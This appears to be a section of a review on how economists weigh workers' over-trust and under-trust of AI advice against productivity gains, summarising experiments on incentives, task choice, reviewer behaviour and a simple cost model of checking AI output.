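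## How economists and management scholars weigh over-trust against productivity

Researchers have drawn four main lessons from experiments like these. Some think workers stop checking because they gain too little from it, so firms should change the incentives. The BCG researchers think the danger is using AI for the wrong tasks. Others worry more about workers who ignore good advice, and some argue that the average gains outweigh the mistakes. Decent evidence supports all four views, partly because their proponents measure success differently.

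### Making it pay to check

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, reduce the incentive problem to one line. A worker can accept the AI's answer or solve the task alone. P_AI and P_H are the chances that the AI and the worker are right, λ is the effort of solving the task, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. The worker does best to accept whenever

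P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

If avoiding the effort is worth a tenth of what is at stake (γ + β), a worker who would be right 90% of the time with effort accepts the answers of any AI that is right at least 80% of the time. This holds even if the worker knows exactly how good the AI is, as in Dell'Acqua's model.

Huang and colleagues add differences in how well people spot errors. In their illustrative example, the worker alone is right 75% of the time and the AI 65%. If doing the task alone takes the worker 2.5 units of effort and being right instead of wrong is worth 14, their formulas imply that the worker hands the task to the AI. A worker who is good at spotting errors (α = 1 in their notation) then checks the output and gets about 80% right. One who is bad at it (α below about 0.18) doesn't check and gets 65% right, ten points worse than without AI. Huang and colleagues also find that,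 over some ranges, strengthening incentives or improving the AI makes the employer's results worse.

Holstein and colleagues tested a bonus for people who solve a task themselves and get it right. They recruited 180 people online, in three groups of 60, to identify up to 30 distorted images in five minutes. An AI suggested a label for each image and showed how confident it was. One group earned 6 pence for every correct answer. Another earned 3 pence, plus 3 pence if they had solved the image themselves. The last group earned 3 pence, plus a 6-pence bonus for solving an image themselves if the AI's confidence on it was low.

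| Group | Accepted the AI's answer | Accuracy | Images completed | Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 | 17.3% |
| Bonus on every image | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 | 45.4% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 | 31.8% |

Both bonuses made people much less likely to accept the AI's answer, but accuracy hardly changed. Holstein and colleagues report that the one-point gain in accuracy from the targeted bonus was highly significant (t = 5.04). However, with 60 people per group, their effect size (d = 0.09) implies a t-statistic of only about 0.5. Their weighting seems to have counted each person many times. The fall in acceptance would still be significant after correcting for this, but the gain in accuracy would not.

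The targeted bonus also slowed people down. Multiplying the averages gives about 15.4 correct answers per person, compared with 16.3 without a bonus. Many people collected bonuses by choosing to solve an image and then entering the AI's label. A firm that pays for independent judgement may have trouble telling it apart from copying.

Qi and Wang cite a 2025 paper in which Bastani and Cachon show that it can become harder to reward people for staying vigilant as AI becomes more reliable.

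### Choosing tasks and training judgement

The BCG researchers would address over-trust by learning where the frontier of AI's abilities lies and training people to recognize it. A trial with social scientists supports this approach, because AI help affected two parts of the same job differently.

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026), Abel Brodeur and colleagues randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave each team a published paper with its data and code. The teams had seven hours to reproduce selected results, look for coding errors and propose further tests of the findings. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and the rest had to let ChatGPT lead, without reading the paper or code themselves.

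| Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI (33 teams) | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT as assistant (35 teams) | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| ChatGPT in the lead (35 teams) | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Teams using ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as teams without AI, and they weren't detectably faster. But they found fewer than half as many major errors, the kind that could affect a paper's claims (p = 0.006). The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance.

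The assisted teams may have read the code less carefully, but Brodeur and colleagues didn't measure that. Assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer prompts found fewer errors, which counts against the idea that heavy users simply stopped paying attention, although there were too few teams to be confident of this. The trial ran in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so its results are weak evidence of which errors people would miss with current models.

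Mapping tasks is also hard because a person and an AI can sometimes do together what neither can do alone. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave BCG consultants data science tasks that were outside their normal skills and that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. Consultants with ChatGPT outscored those without it by 49 percentage points on coding, 20 on statistics and 17 on prediction, on a scale based on professional data scientists' scores. A firm that limited ChatGPT to tasks it could solve alone would have missed these gains.

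The abstract reports a sample of 573 consultants, but the main text describes a trial with 986, of whom 487 submitted work. Because so many dropped out, the comparison could be misleading if having ChatGPT affected who finished.

The results are discouraging about training. The consultants with ChatGPT had 20 minutes of instruction and then worked on two 90-minute tasks. Afterwards, they were worse than the control group at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve, and no better at answering technical questions without it. The instruction was about using ChatGPT effectively, so a course about its failures might work better, but practice alone evidently didn't teach people its limits.

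### When workers ignore good advice

The recruiters lost more by overriding good advice than by following bad advice, and Collins concluded that firms should take people out of such decisions. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) shows that some of this under-trust comes from worrying about how it looks to rely on AI.

Almog hired 450 freelancers in the United States to sort 50 blurred images each into 16 categories. For each image, they chose a category, then saw the recommendation of an AI they knew was right 85% of the time, and could switch to its answer. An HR specialist rated the workers afterwards, and a better rating improved their chance of another job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate each worker was and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

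Workers whose switching was private switched on 30.5% of images and got 79.1% right. Those whose switching was visible to the specialist switched on 26.2% and got 76.4% right. The second group spent about two seconds longer on their first choices, but those choices were no more accurate. They were also no better at deciding which advice to reject, and overriding the AI at random would have reduced their accuracy about as much. Both groups would have done better on average by always following the AI.

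The workers had reason to worry. Almog asked some of them to rate other workers, and paid them based partly on the accuracy of the workers they rated highly. These raters still penalized a worker slightly more for adopting three AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer. Telling workers that the HR specialist already knew their good track record didn't help either.

This evidence comes from a task at which the AI was far better than people, whose first choices were right only about 55% of the time. Holstein and colleagues used similar distorted images, but selected them so that people did better than the AI on a third, worse on a third and about equally well on the rest. That selection is largely why overriding the AI looks more sensible in their experiment than in Almog's. Managers often don't know which experiment is the better guide to a real job.

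People may also misjudge their own ability. In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalyses data on 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI. Their average accuracy, judged against a panel of five experts, was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. The less accurate radiologists gained more because they had more room to improve. Radiologists of similar accuracy gained more if they were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to how often they were right. Calibration that was one standard deviation better was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gain from AI.

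Better calibration could reduce both over-trust and under-trust, since a worker who knows when they are likely to be wrong can follow the AI in those cases and override it in others. But Martin didn't test whether improving people's calibration makes them better at using AI. The result is also somewhat fragile, because it isn't statistically significant in the largest of the three groups, which has 159 radiologists (p = 0.17).

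### When average gains outweigh the mistakes

Employers may reasonably accept some over-trust if AI helps enough overall. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) makes this argument about reviewers of default judgments, which are rulings against a defendant who didn't respond. Reviewers with AI followed some wrong recommendations in cases that people without AI got right. But they caught most of the AI's mistakes and gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones.

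*Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, with 5,940 customer service agents who had less than a year in the job. Alibaba gave about half of them an AI assistant that diagnosed the customer's problem and suggested a solution at the start of each chat. Over four weeks and about 2.6 million chats in early 2024, agents with the assistant identified problems 8.2% faster and finished chats 1.1% sooner. Customer ratings rose by 0.04 on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within three days, about 38%, didn't change.

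These averages include some losses. Ratings rose by 0.81 for the fifth of agents with the lowest previous ratings, but fell by 0.28 for the top fifth. The top agents' customers also became 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. Over-trust is an unlikely explanation, because the top agents used the assistant in only 18% of chats, compared with 39% for the bottom fifth. Ni and colleagues suggest that the assistant disrupted the top agents' routines. Agents handled several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each customer and replied more slowly later in the chat.

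Part of this may reflect luck in the earlier ratings, as with the BCG consultants. The estimates seem too large. They imply that using the assistant in every chat would raise the bottom group's ratings by 2.1 points out of five, a lot for a tool that only drafts the opening.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Ten months later, the average developer was submitting 2.09 times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as in early 2025. The changes were also larger, so developers hadn't simply split their work into smaller pieces. The share that developers later undid fell slightly.

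Only part of this increase came from AI. After adjusting for company-wide trends, He and colleagues put the gain at about 1.46 times. They are unsure of the exact size because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it.

Human checking declined as output grew. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an automated AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written review comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. Reviewers may have trusted the code too much, but they were also overloaded, with about twice as many pull requests each.

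The steady revert rate is reassuring about sudden failures but much less so about unnoticed mistakes, because a developer can revert a change only after someone finds a problem with it, and fewer people were looking. He and his colleagues also had no data on service outages or on how hard the new code will be to maintain.

Human review has also declined in open-source projects for AI research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined at least 54,000 accepted pull requests per quarter from such projects and found that human reviewers left fewer comments per line on all kinds of code. Changes that showed signs of AI use typically had a review rate about 8 points lower than others. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who submit many changes.

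### Why all four views can fit the data

The conclusion researchers draw from an experiment often depends on what they compare the results with. Almog's workers whose AI use was private did about 24 points better than their own first choices, which shows that AI is very useful, but 6 points worse than the AI alone, which shows that people use it badly. Averages can also hide rare errors. Brodeur and colleagues would have found almost no harm from AI assistance if they had measured only whether teams reproduced the results.

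Suppose, as an invented example, that a worker's time costs $1 a minute. A case takes 10 minutes without AI, 4 minutes with AI and no check, and 7 minutes with AI and a check. The worker alone makes 10 errors per thousand cases. The AI makes 20, and a check catches half of them. Each error costs the firm $500.

| Per 1,000 cases | Cost of time | Errors | Cost of errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
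| No AI | $10,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| AI, no check | $4,000 | 20 | $10,000 | $14,000 |
| AI with a check | $7,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $12,000 |

Unchecked AI saves the firm $1,000 on average, even though it doubles the number of errors. But over-trust costs the firm $2,000, the extra amount it would save if workers checked the AI's output. A worker who bears none of the cost of errors has no reason to check.

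Checking pays when

L × [e·d − (1 − e)·f] > c,

where L is the cost of an error, e is the AI's error rate, d is the share of its errors that the worker catches, f is the share of its right answers that the worker wrongly changes, and c is the cost of a check. In the example, a $3 check prevents one error per hundred cases, so it breaks even when an error costs $300. If the AI were wrong in 10% of cases instead of 2%, the break-even point would fall to $60. If the worker caught only a tenth of the errors instead of half, it would rise to $1,500.

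Under-trust can matter even more, because with a very accurate AI, even a small tendency to override good advice can cancel out the benefit of checking. Suppose the worker catches half of the AI's errors but also changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. Per thousand cases, checking then removes 10 errors but adds 9.8, so it is worth doing only if an error costs more than $15,000.

So a firm needs to know how well its own workers spot errors, and this varies a lot. The people reviewing default judgments caught most of the AI's mistakes. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports less encouraging results on 122 low-confidence questions. AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but brought no statistically significant gain where it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the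 time.

### Remedies can work against each other

A remedy for over-trust can make under-trust worse. A targeted bonus tested by Holstein and colleagues reduced acceptance of the AI's answer from 73% to 52% on images where the AI was better than people. Accuracy on those images still rose, perhaps because many people entered the AI's label themselves, but a firm can't count on getting the same result.

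Correcting workers' beliefs about the AI seems safer, but its value depends on whether they overestimate or underestimate it. In Qi and Wang's model, workers who overestimate the AI cut their effort too far, and the firm's results can get worse as the AI improves. It helps to tell these workers how good the AI really is. Workers who underestimate the AI put extra effort into each project, which may benefit the firm, so correcting them doesn't always raise its profit. Qi and Wang also consider charging workers for part of the AI's running costs, so that they use it on fewer projects and take more care over each. This works best when the AI is cheap, because a high charge would discourage workers from using it at all.

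Almog's results suggest hiding from managers how often each worker follows the AI. Doing so would probably have made his workers more accurate, but it would also keep managers from spotting anyone who approves everything without reading it.
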